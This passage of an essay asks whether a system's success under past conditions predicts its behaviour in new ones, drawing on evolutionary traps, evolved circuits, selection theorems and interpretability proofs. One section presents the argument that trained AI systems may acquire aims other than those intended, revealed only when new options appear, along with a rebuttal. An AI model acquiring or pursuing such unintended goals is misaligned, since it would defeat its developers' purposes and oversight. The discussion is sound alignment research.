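Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give another reason, which is that animals misjudge their situation. In their model, an agent can eat some food or leave it. It goes on to reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. It sees an imperfect signal of each probability and has to interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is much less reliable. Reproducing has a utility of 1, and the act of eating has a utility of *y*, which selection can adjust. If δ is the agent's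 estimate of *p* − *q*, the agent eats when:

*y* + δ > 0

They prove that the best value of *y* satisfies:

E[*p* − *q* | δ = −*y*] = 0

This means the agent should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating really are equally good on average, given its estimate. If its estimates are right when it thinks the two are equal, *y* should be zero, and the agent needs no taste for eating. Otherwise, a taste for eating can correct its mistakes.

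In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent perceives it exactly. *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of it is pure noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises the agent's chance of reproducing from 50% to about 52.5%.

If food becomes plentiful and *q* rises to 80%, the agent with a taste for eating reproduces about 63% of the time, but it would reproduce 73% of the time without that taste. Selection gave the agent a preference that improved its decisions in the old conditions but makes them worse in the new ones.

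### Rules that fit one environment

In *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2007), Houston, McNamara and Steer point out that several rules may do well where an animal evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new environment such as a laboratory. Selection doesn't favour one rule over another if both lead to equal reproductive success.

In *matching*, an animal divides its attempts among food sources so that each yields a reward on the same fraction of attempts. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* explains that researchers first saw this in pigeons and later in flies, mice, rats, monkeys and people. Suppose one source yields a reward on 20% of attempts, however often the animal tries it. The other has a 10% chance of producing a reward in each period, and the reward stays there until the animal collects it. An animal that matches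 tries the second source about every other time and collects about 20 rewards in 100 attempts. It would collect almost 25 if it tried the second source only every eighth time. But when both sources refill like the second one, matching is usually close to the best an animal can do.

Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer call a simple rule *ecologically rational* if it succeeds by fitting the structure of its environment. One of their examples is a rule for guessing which of two German cities is larger. A person checks clues from most to least reliable and stops at the first one that separates the cities, such as having a team in the top football league. The football clue works because big German cities tend to have such teams. It would mislead people in a country whose best teams came from small towns.

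Fawcett, Fallenstein (also a co-author of MIRI's agenda) and colleagues apply the same idea to animals in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*. For example, people see streaks in basketball even when each shot is independent of the last. This tendency may have evolved because food in nature tends to come in clumps, so finding some makes it more likely that there is more nearby.

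Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found a more serious mistake in starlings. The birds chose between options that gave food with different probabilities after a delay. They strongly preferred the option with the lower probability if it signalled right after they chose whether food was coming, although they could not use the information. When the signal came just before the outcome, the preference disappeared. In the wild, early information is valuable because a predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase.

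The starlings' preference would increase their gains if they could use the information, so Vasconcelos and colleagues regard the mistake as evidence that selection shaped the birds' decisions well. They seem to be right, but this does little to help predict how a starling will behave in a new situation.

Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, show that selection can favour choices that violate the usual axioms of rationality, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. One reason is that the options available now can indicate which options will be available later. An observer therefore has to know a good deal about an animal's environment to work out the right standard for judging whether it is irrational.

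### Evolutionary traps

Ecologists use the term *evolutionary trap* for a change that makes a once-reliable cue lead animals to a bad choice. Australia has no native toads, and in 1935 people brought in poisonous cane toads to control beetles that damaged sugar cane. Predators that had always eaten frogs safely also ate the toads. Letnic, Webb and Shine reported in 2008 that the density of freshwater crocodiles fell by as much as 77% in parts of one river system after the toads arrived. This is also a trap in Kosoy's sense for a crocodile that dies from its first toad, because it cannot learn from the mistake.

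Recent adaptation created a trap for a population of Edith's checkerspot, a native butterfly, in a Nevada meadow. Ranchers had introduced a European plantain along with their cattle, and the caterpillars survived better on it than on their usual plant. Over several decades, the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs only on the plantain. When the ranchers removed the cattle in 2005, grass grew up around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth. Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, report that the population died out and that they saw no butterflies there from 2008 to 2012.

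The old food plant was still growing in drier parts of the meadow, where the change had little effect. Butterflies that still used it to some extent could have survived, but while the cattle were there, selection had favoured those that gave it up. The butterflies had come to depend on the cattle roughly as Layzell's oscillators depended on the soldering iron, except that the butterflies had at first managed without cattle.

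Biologists report cases like these because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often animals choose badly after a change. Rats and pigeons have done very well in cities. But the cases do show that a long record of success, or even recent improvement, doesn't rule out complete failure when one condition changes.

### When evolution generalises

Leslie Valiant, the computer scientist who introduced probably approximately correct learning, extended it to natural selection in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, and an ideal rule gives the best response to each. Each generation produces a limited number of mutants, each tested on a limited number of experiences. Selection keeps a mutant that is measurably better than its parent or, if there is none, one that is about as good. Valiant calls a class of ideal rules *evolvable*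 if this process comes close to any rule in the class with a practical number of generations, mutants and experiences.

In Valiant's model, if all combinations of conditions are equally common, evolution can find any rule of the form "flee if it is large and fast and close". It can't find all rules of the form "flee if an odd number of these 20 conditions hold". A mutant that tracks 19 of the conditions agrees with the ideal rule only half the time, no better than guessing, so selection doesn't favor partial progress. Even for rules that can evolve, Valiant measures success on new cases drawn from the same conditions that selection acted on, so his results don't cover unfamiliar situations, such as a crocodile meeting its first toad.

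Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested whether variety helps with conditions that selection has never covered. They simulated a network of genes that turns an embryo into an insect-like adult with four body parts, each of which has two useful forms, such as wings or no wings. They defined a family of eight target bodies that combine these forms in different ways. Selection favoured only three of them, one at a time, switching targets after a fixed number of generations. They then fed random embryos into the evolved network to see which adults it produced.

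The bodies the network produced depended on how often the target switched. With a switch every 2 generations, it produced a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. With a switch every 4 million generations, it produced only the first target. With a switch every 40,000, it produced all three and, less often, three bodies from the family that selection had never favoured. No rate produced all eight bodies in the family. In runs with a switch every 20,000 generations, the match to the three past targets kept improving, but the match to the whole family improved at first and then got worse, which machine learning researchers call overfitting.

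They also tried standard remedies for overfitting. Adding random noise to the targets helped slightly, as did penalising strong connections between genes. A penalty that favoured fewer connections worked much better, and the network then produced all eight bodies. But the penalty had to be the right size. The simulation worked at 0.22, but at 0.4 the network retained nothing useful about any of the targets.

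This result is good evidence that selection can prepare a lineage for something it hasn't encountered. Selection succeeded here because the four parts vary independently in the family, so any link between wings and tail in the three targets was accidental, and a network with few connections doesn't encode accidental links. If wings were useful only with a certain tail, the penalty on connections might remove a link that mattered. Kouvaris and colleagues also tested only new combinations of old parts, not a body with a part that selection had never favoured.

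*Evolutionary Connectionism*, from the same line of research, argues that the likeness between evolution and learning is much more than superficial. Still, the benefit goes mainly to descendants. A lineage with the right network adapts to a new target in fewer generations, but this doesn't help an individual insect that develops the wrong wings.

### Making faults part of the task

Engineers who evolve circuits can choose the variety of conditions their circuits face. Adrian Thompson, who later evolved the tone discriminator that worked only at the temperature of his lab, considered how to do this for broken components. In *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems* (1995), he started from a circuit that used 32 bits of memory to steer a two-wheeled robot away from walls. It coped quite well when he set each bit wrongly in turn, though he couldn't tell how much of this was due to evolution and how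 much to the circuit's basic design.

He had a reason to think evolution contributed. A mutation flips a bit just as such a fault does, and a design tends to spread if its slight mutants also work. In one simulation, the string 00000 scored 10 but all its near neighbours scored nothing, while 11111 scored 9 and its nearest neighbours scored 5. Populations that started at 00000 almost always moved to the slightly worse but safer 11111. The effect was small on more realistic problems, where a single mutation harmed evolved designs only 5% less than it harmed equally good designs that had not evolved.

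For other faults, Thompson proposed making tolerance part of the task by introducing the faults while scoring each circuit, but he did not run this experiment. He expected that testing every circuit with every fault would take too long, and that if each circuit were tested with only a few random faults, some might score best by luck. He suggested evolving the faults too, so that they continue to target the circuits' weak points. This could make testing much more efficient, but someone still has to specify what kinds of fault can occur.

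He made one fault permanent and let the evolution continue. Performance fell sharply, then recovered fully within 10 generations. That is a good result for a process that can keep running, but a robot already working in a factory can't go through another 10 generations of evolution.

### The argument from contraception

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses human evolution as a warning about trained AI systems. Selection favoured our ancestors only for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting things such as sex and sweet food, which used to help them do that. People have since invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which satisfy those wants without helping to pass on genes. Someone who knew only what selection favoured would have struggled to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who train a system for one purpose should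 likewise expect it to acquire other aims, and that the difference may appear only when the system has new options.

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, had answered earlier versions of this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared point at which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Pope points out that selection changes genes rather than training brains directly. Genes set up a brain's learning process and innate rewards, and each brain then learns within one lifetime. Developers directly adjust the network that will act, so what a person learns during life is a better comparison for AI training.

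He also objects that modern people learned in a world that already had contraception, rather than growing up on the savanna and then moving to a city. Comparing them with their ancestors is therefore like comparing two networks trained on different data, which is weak evidence about how one trained network will behave after a shift. Pope attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on knowledge that had previously died with them. He sees no similar barrier for AI training to remove.

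Pope is right that the human example is weak evidence about how often training goes wrong. But his second objection is less convincing when applied to innate rewards. Those did evolve under old conditions and now operate under new ones. For example, people still enjoy sweetness when it comes from a sweetener with no calories. Developers face a similar problem if they design a reward for one setting and let a system keep learning from it in another.

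Samuelson and Swinkels's model also gives some support to each side. It explains why selection would produce a desire for sex itself, since our ancestors could not inherit accurate knowledge of what leads to descendants. An agent that fully understood its world would do best by valuing only descendants. A language model learns a great deal about the world from text before developers reward it for anything, so it may have less need for such substitutes. But even if valuing only the intended result would be best, training may not find that solution.

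### What varied in the past and what stayed the same

Another example from Samuelson and Swinkels helps explain which parts of an animal's behaviour will adjust to new conditions. Suppose that throughout human evolution the movements of game changed quickly, in ways a hunter could observe, while the risk of famine stayed about the same. A hunter who calls off a trip because it looks dangerous will often be right. But someone who leaves a steak because food seems plentiful will often be wrong, because a few good years are weak evidence of whether famine will come next year.

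The best inherited preferences would therefore leave the decision to hunt fairly open to judgement, but make it hard for people to refuse a steak already in front of them. Discomfort at the sight of uneaten food has this effect, because people who stay at home instead of hunting don't feel it. People with such preferences would adapt quickly if the herds moved, but they would keep eating as if famine were possible long after the risk had passed.

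Varied past conditions are thus a good reason to expect a system to cope with further changes of the same kind, provided it could detect the earlier changes and did worse when it ignored them. Robson's animals can handle new probabilities for this reason, and the simulated gene networks can produce new combinations of familiar parts.

Varying one condition during evolution gives little protection against a change in a different condition. If the soldering iron had stayed plugged in throughout, Layzell could have evolved his oscillators on a thousand different boards and still ended up with some that needed the iron to work.

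## The view that success on varied tasks forces the right internal structure

Success on varied tasks may also be evidence of a system's internal structure. If only systems with a certain structure can do well at enough different tasks, then a system that does well must have this structure, which may help it with tasks nobody has tried. A *selection theorem* is a proof that any system doing well enough on a stated range of tasks must have a certain structure. In 2021, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out a programme for finding such theorems. Robson's result about inherited utilities has much the same form. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* lists world models, modularity and general-purpose search among the structures researchers hope to derive.

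A selection theorem applies to any individual system that does well on the stated tasks, however it was produced, whereas most bounds from learning theory apply to a procedure for producing systems. A selection theorem could therefore partly meet Soares and Fallenstein's demand for a theory of one particular system, provided someone can show that the system does well on those tasks.

### Two older arguments

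In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which people often take to mean that anything able to control a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt object that this reading goes beyond the actual theorem. Conant and Ashby showed only that some optimal regulator gives a fixed response to each state of the system, and this response can be the same in every state. For example, if keeping a valve shut holds a water tank at a constant level whatever the weather, then a valve that has rusted shut is an optimal regulator, even though it contains no model of the weather.

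*Coherence arguments* are meant to derive consistent preferences instead. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B. It would end up with B again, having paid three times. Philosophers call this a money pump, and Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) investigates whether such cases show that rational preferences must fit expected utility theory. Some AI safety researchers argue that an advanced system won't throw away things it values, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* adds that any remaining inconsistencies may be too subtle for people to notice, in which case people may as well treat the system as consistent.

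Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) denies that any theorem supports this conclusion. The most cited theorem, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, and it doesn't involve exploitation. One of the axioms, *completeness*, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. But someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg.

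Such a person seems open to a money pump. They could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and be a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that they can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they have already given up the egg with the dollar, they keep the album rather than take the egg alone. This is no sacrifice, because they don't prefer the egg to the album. If they know in advance which trades are coming and their preferences contain no cycles, the policy protects them without ever requiring them to act against a preference. They can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

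Even a successful coherence argument would not show that a system's beliefs are true. A robot could have consistent preferences and still falsely believe that the engineers work on the roof. Richens and colleagues also point out that theorems of this kind can assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random.

### Coping with changes requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem does concern true beliefs. They proved that a nearly correct causal model is enough for low regret under interventions, and that the converse also holds. A *local* intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as setting the temperature to 20 degrees or raising it by 5. Suppose an agent's regret stays low under every local intervention, and also when chance determines which of several such interventions happens. Then, except in finely balanced cases,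 anyone who knows how the agent would act under each change can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. For small regrets, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret, and if there is no regret the model is exact.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a particular treatment. With invented numbers, suppose the treatment leaves 20% of patients ill, and the doctor has to label each patient "ill" or "well" without examining them. The doctor learns that a share *q* of the patients are certain to be ill and that the rest have had the treatment. The chance that any one patient is ill is then:

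*q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*)

This probability reaches one half when *q* is 37.5%, so a doctor with zero regret switches from "well" to "ill" at that point. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the 20% from it without seeing a patient. The proof uses many such mixtures to recover the other probabilities and causal links, including links between variables the agent never observes.

The doctor in this example knows what has changed. Coping with an unannounced change is harder, so an agent that manages it must have at least as much causal knowledge.

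The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Medical records may show that a disease and a symptom tend to occur together without showing which causes the other. An agent needs to know the causal direction to cope with interventions on both. If neither the data nor any further assumption settles it, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these interventions, however large the network or the data set.

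The theorem adds little reason to trust a system in new situations, though, because it assumes that the agent already does well under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have part of the causal model, but they do not prove it. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect its surroundings, so it fits a doctor making a diagnosis better than one giving a treatment. They think they could remove this restriction.

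### Pursuing many goals requires a world model

The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues assumes success at varied goals in a single unchanging environment. It is a more promising basis for trust, because success at a limited set of simple goals implies knowledge that would be useful for any other goal in that environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is given a goal, which is a sequence of steps such as "reach the office, then alert an engineer", or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is its number of steps. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ up to depth *n* if, for every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.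 For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ at 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses goals that make the agent reveal its predictions. Suppose turning left at the stairs takes the maintenance robot to the engineers' office nine times in ten. Its goal is to press one of two buttons and then turn left at the stairs on ten separate occasions. It succeeds if it presses button A and then reaches the office at most *k* times, or if it presses button B and then reaches the office more than *k* times.

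When *k* is 8, button B offers a 74% chance of success, so a perfect robot presses it. When *k* is 9, B succeeds only if the robot reaches the office all ten times, a 35% chance, so the robot presses A. An observer who sets this goal with every *k* from 0 to 10 and notes where the robot switches can conclude that it reaches the office about nine times in ten. The observer needs to see only the first button press each time, not the robot's trips on the stairs. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, but with δ at 0.1 it can press the worse button only if that button offers at least 90% of the better one's chance of success.

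Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a full world model. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If goals have up to 101 steps, enough for 50 attempts at a transition, and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when *P* is 0.5. When *P* is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015, a bound larger than *P* itself.

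The agent may therefore know nothing about rare events. An event with a 1% chance of happening on each attempt has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 attempts, so betting that it will happen "at most 0 times" is correct. An agent that thought the event impossible would act the same way. To guarantee an error below 0.001 for this event, the goals would need about 22,000 steps. A robot's owners would presumably want its model to include a rare event as harmful as falling down the stairs onto somebody.

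Long goals can make up for a poor success rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 901 steps gives the same bound as the agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps. For a near-perfect agent, the error shrinks faster with goal length than the formula implies.

### Extracting the model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, so the procedure had 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted model fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate on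 average.

These agents planned with an explicit, built-in world model. The extraction procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment tests the procedure fairly. The experiment provides no evidence that an agent without a built-in model will acquire one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) supply some of that evidence in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They studied agents with no built-in model that store only an estimate of how much future reward each action will bring. With a single goal, these estimates may not show where an action leads. Suppose the only reward in a maze is 1 for reaching the exit, and it loses 10% of its value with each step. Every room three steps from the exit is then worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. An agent can therefore learn that a door leads to a room worth 0.73 without learning which room it is. A second goal elsewhere in the maze can distinguish these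 rooms, because they will usually be at different distances from it.

Letcher and colleagues' method searches for the world model that best fits the agent's stored estimates for all its goals. In a simple grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes blew the agent off course, and 20 were enough when the agent sometimes teleported at random. They also trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to four positions. The model they extracted was also accurate about the arm's speed, even though speed had never affected the agent's reward. They then trained new policies entirely inside this model, and the policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds in the original simulation. Agents that performed better yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

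This is good evidence that practice on a few tasks can give a system knowledge that is useful for other tasks. But the original agent did not apply that knowledge to those other tasks. Letcher and colleagues had to extract it and train new policies with it. Richens and colleagues make a similar point about their theorem, which proves that the agent's policy contains a world model but not that the agent plans with it.

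The procedure of Richens and colleagues can also recover an agent's mistaken beliefs. If we assume only that the agent pursues its goals well according to its own model, the same questions reveal that model, even if the model is wrong. For example, before sending a robot to look for the engineers, a developer could find out that it expects them to be in their old building.

### One-step goals

Agents that pursue only one-step goals are an exception. To choose well, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the goal immediately, but not how likely. If two doors lead to the office equally often, choosing either is optimal whether they lead there 1% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot infer anything about the size of any transition probability from even a perfect record on every one-step goal. No procedure could extract a world model from such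 a record, because an agent can achieve it without having one.

Layzell's circuits were even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. He selected them for a single task and never gave them a goal to pursue, so they could oscillate without a model of anything.

### Average performance, random behaviour and hidden states

Testers cannot check that an agent does well on every goal up to some depth. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces this requirement with low *average* regret over some distribution of tests, which testers can estimate by sampling. Nayebi's theorems also allow the agent to act partly at random. They treat each test as a bet between two options, one of which succeeds exactly when the other fails. If the better option has a chance of ½ + *m*, and the agent picks the worse one with probability *w*, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success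 rate is:

*w* × 4*m* ÷ (1 + 2*m*)

An agent with a regret of 2% picks the worse of two options only 3% of the time if their chances of success are 75% and 25%. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it picks the worse one about half the time, so it may be guessing. Low regret therefore requires an agent to predict correctly only when one option is clearly better.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. Suppose the robot faces a closed office door and has to bet on whether anyone is inside. The chance that someone is inside is 90% if the robot saw an engineer go in, and 10% if it saw the last engineer leave. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret is then at least 44%. An agent with low regret on such bets must remember what it saw.

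An agent's bets may leave the probabilities unclear, because the best bet is the same whether the chance of winning is 60% or 90%. Nayebi proves that an observer can recover the probability by offering the agent a choice between the bet and lotteries with various known odds. If the agent prefers the bet to a lottery with an 80% chance of winning, but not to one with a 95% chance, the probability is presumably between 80% and 95%.

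Cifuentes points out that the goals central to the 2025 proof only require an agent to judge which of two events is more likely. The agent could move around the world at random. The goals are in effect prediction questions that the agent answers by pressing a button, so it is not very surprising that an agent that answers thousands of them correctly must contain the answers. It would be more impressive to derive a world model from success at ordinary useful work.

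Nayebi concedes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between conditions that its tests never distinguish, such as a soldering iron being on or off. This limitation matters more for unanticipated situations. The proofs also have to exclude sets of tests in which the same answer is almost always right, because an agent that always gave that answer would have very low regret.

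### How much a single task reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the more ordinary case of one task. They find the class of goals in the 2025 theorem unnatural, so they ask how much an optimal policy for a single reward function reveals about its environment. For an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, the answer is:

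*n* × log₂ *m* bits

The proof relies on a symmetry. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of another policy's actions creates an environment where the second policy is optimal. If all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely to begin with, each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments. There are *mⁿ* policies that pick one of *m* actions in each of *n* states, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/*mⁿ* of the original set. This holds for any reward function that gives some states more reward than others.

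With 20 states and five actions, the optimal policy reveals about 46 bits about the environment, which is the most a list of 20 choices can hold. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so the policy reveals on average about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent can therefore be expert at one task and know almost nothing about how its environment works.

### Agent-like behaviour and agent-like structure

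That list of 20 choices also produces perfect behaviour without anything like a mind's machinery. It contains information about the environment but doesn't predict, compare or plan. Harwood and colleagues say that their result doesn't show what form a world model takes. They connect their work to the *agent-like structure problem*, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's internal organisation, such as a world model and a process that uses it to search for good actions.

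Whether the robot plans with a map or works from a list of responses matters in new situations. If the engineers move and the robot learns their new location, it has to change only one entry in a map to get all its later decisions right, but it may have to replace a great many responses in a list.

An agent that pursues goals that take many steps has to respond to what has already happened, and with 20 states there are about ten trillion possible sequences of ten states. No realistic system could store a separate response to each sequence for every goal, so it must exploit patterns. But it might do this with a large collection of shortcuts that work well in the tested tasks, without a general planner. The theorems about world models do not rule this out, because they establish what information a policy contains, not how the system uses it.

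### New surroundings and other aims

All the theorems about pursuing many goals assume that the environment's probabilities stay the same. Succeeding in the old building can require a robot to have an accurate model of it, but that model is little help if the engineers have moved. Richens and colleagues show that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

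For example, suppose a bearing overheats and a fault light comes on at the same moment. A robot can learn how its actions affect the heat and the light together, and use this to achieve any goal in the factory, without knowing which causes the other. If somebody then unscrews the bulb, a robot whose model treats the light as the cause of the heat will wrongly predict that the bearing has cooled down. Under the 2025 theorem, this robot would still count as having an accurate world model.

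Selection theorems may therefore be more useful for showing when not to expect success. If a system can do well on a range of tasks only by having certain knowledge, and its training could not have provided that knowledge, it must do badly on some of those tasks. Richens and colleagues likewise argue that where it is infeasible to learn a good model of the surroundings, no agent can be guaranteed to do well on long tasks, and agents will need to do some learning while in use. A developer could apply this before testing by asking whether the training data contain any evidence about what happens when a given condition changes. The data will often contain none if that condition was the same throughout training.

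Knowing how the world works also does not determine what a system will try to do. Richens and Everitt prove that the same causal model can serve any objective that depends on the variables it covers. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to drive a simulated car up a hill, some with goals about the car's position and others with goals about its speed, and extracted almost identical world models from them. Someone who examined only these models could not tell which goals an agent had.

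The theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the agent pursues whatever goal someone gives it. Richens and colleagues still hope that extracting world models will make capable agents safer, because people could check an agent's plans using its own knowledge, which gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. Such a model could predict that a plan will leave the engineers locked in their office. People would still have to notice this and object, and the agent would have to change its plan in response.

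## The view that the particular mechanism must be explained

A selection theorem can show that a system contains certain information, but not what the system does with it. To find that out, researchers have to examine the particular system and look for a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of how its internal parts produce its behaviour. An engineer who knows which parts matter, and what those parts depend on, may be able to predict what the system will do in untested conditions.

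Adrian Thompson's tone discriminator is a hard test of this idea, because nothing in the search that produced it favoured circuits people could understand.

### The tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Its output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip on which software sets what each cell does and which of its neighbours it connects to. The search could use 100 cells and encoded each candidate circuit in 1,800 bits.

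The task would be trivial with a clock or a capacitor to time the signal, but the circuit had neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people told Thompson that the task couldn't be done.

Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and its score was essentially the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. No circuit in the first generation of 50 could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

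The circuit did worse on a second chip of the same type. When the temperature changed, it still worked, but the frequencies it separated moved up or down.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that *clamped* them one at a time, fixing a cell's output at 0 or 1, and kept each clamp only if the score didn't fall. He counted 32 cells in the working circuit. Clamping some cells badly damaged the circuit's performance even though no path of wires led from them to the output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

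### A partial explanation

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell reported a much fuller analysis. One aim was to rule out a sudden change in behaviour after a long period of normal running. Even a simple circuit with feedback can change in this way, perhaps permanently, without any outside disturbance. A search that scores circuits on brief tests, such as half-second ones, will not weed these circuits out.

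They began by treating each cell as an ordinary logic gate and drawing a circuit diagram, which had three parts containing loops. The tones are square waves, so the input is high for half of each cycle. According to the diagram, a high input breaks all the loops in two of the parts, and their gates settle at fixed values within 20 billionths of a second. The third part holds the output steady. The whole circuit should therefore be still for almost all of the high half-cycle, which lasts 500 millionths of a second for the slow tone and 50 millionths for the fast one.

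This made the circuit's success puzzling. Tests with single pulses showed that the output takes its correct value within 200 billionths of a second after a pulse ends, so something must record the pulse's length while every gate is idle. Thompson and Layzell found it hard to believe that the gates were idle and checked in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during a pulse. They routed signals from every loop to an outside pin and saw no activity. They also built a detector for pulses too brief to see, in case some were circulating in the loops, and found none.

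Thompson and Layzell also failed to reproduce the circuit. Their simulation never separated the tones, whatever delays and stray capacitances they tried. A copy made from separate chips didn't either. They then went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse was. Its parent could not do this, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took an input it didn't use. This pointed to some physical property of the chip. Thompson and Layzell guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging during the pulse, but never identified the effect.

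They did work out how the rest of the circuit uses the effect, which changes how the first part starts to oscillate when the pulse ends. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie along the signal paths between the parts. Changing the delays on those paths in a simulation had much the same result as interfering with the cells, which suggests that the cells fine-tune the timing.

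The gap in the explanation mattered much less for predicting sudden long-term changes. Every high half-cycle forces all the gates into the same stable state, so a strange pattern in the loops can't last even a thousandth of a second. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. They based this prediction about one specific circuit on how it worked, and the prediction covered a far longer period than anyone had tested. That is close to what Soares and Fallenstein ask for, although it covers only one danger.

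Even this argument has a weak point. The reset doesn't control whatever records the length of a pulse, since that changes while the gates are still, and an effect that nobody has identified might drift over the years. The analysis also can't be used to calculate how the circuit will perform on another chip, since that probably depends on the part that remains unexplained. A partial explanation can support predictions that don't depend on the missing part, and an analyst has to judge case by case which those are.

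### Why Rice's theorem is not the obstacle

Software avoids most of these physical complications. A neural network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to each input, and anyone with a copy can read them all. So it should be possible to prove things about the network's behaviour, but people sometimes object that Rice's theorem makes this impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever opens a valve. Someone could give the checker a program that runs a calculation and then opens the valve. This program opens the valve only if the calculation finishes, so the checker could be used to tell, for every calculation, whether it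 finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem therefore rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that prints "closed" and stops never opens the valve. A checker can also work on many programs without ever being wrong if it may answer "don't know".

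An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps to produce each output, so in principle one could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. In practice, this would take too much computation. For example, a network that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs.

### Proofs that use an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that knowing how a network works can make such a proof much shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind modern language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all, and the networks got 99.92% right on average.

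All the networks used roughly the same method. A transformer's *attention* determines how much weight each input gets. In these networks, increasing an input by one multiplied its weight by about 3.4. If the inputs are 7, 12, 30 and 31, 31 gets about 77% of the weight and 30 gets nearly all the rest. Another part of the network copies the inputs to the output in proportion to their weights, so the network usually outputs the largest number.

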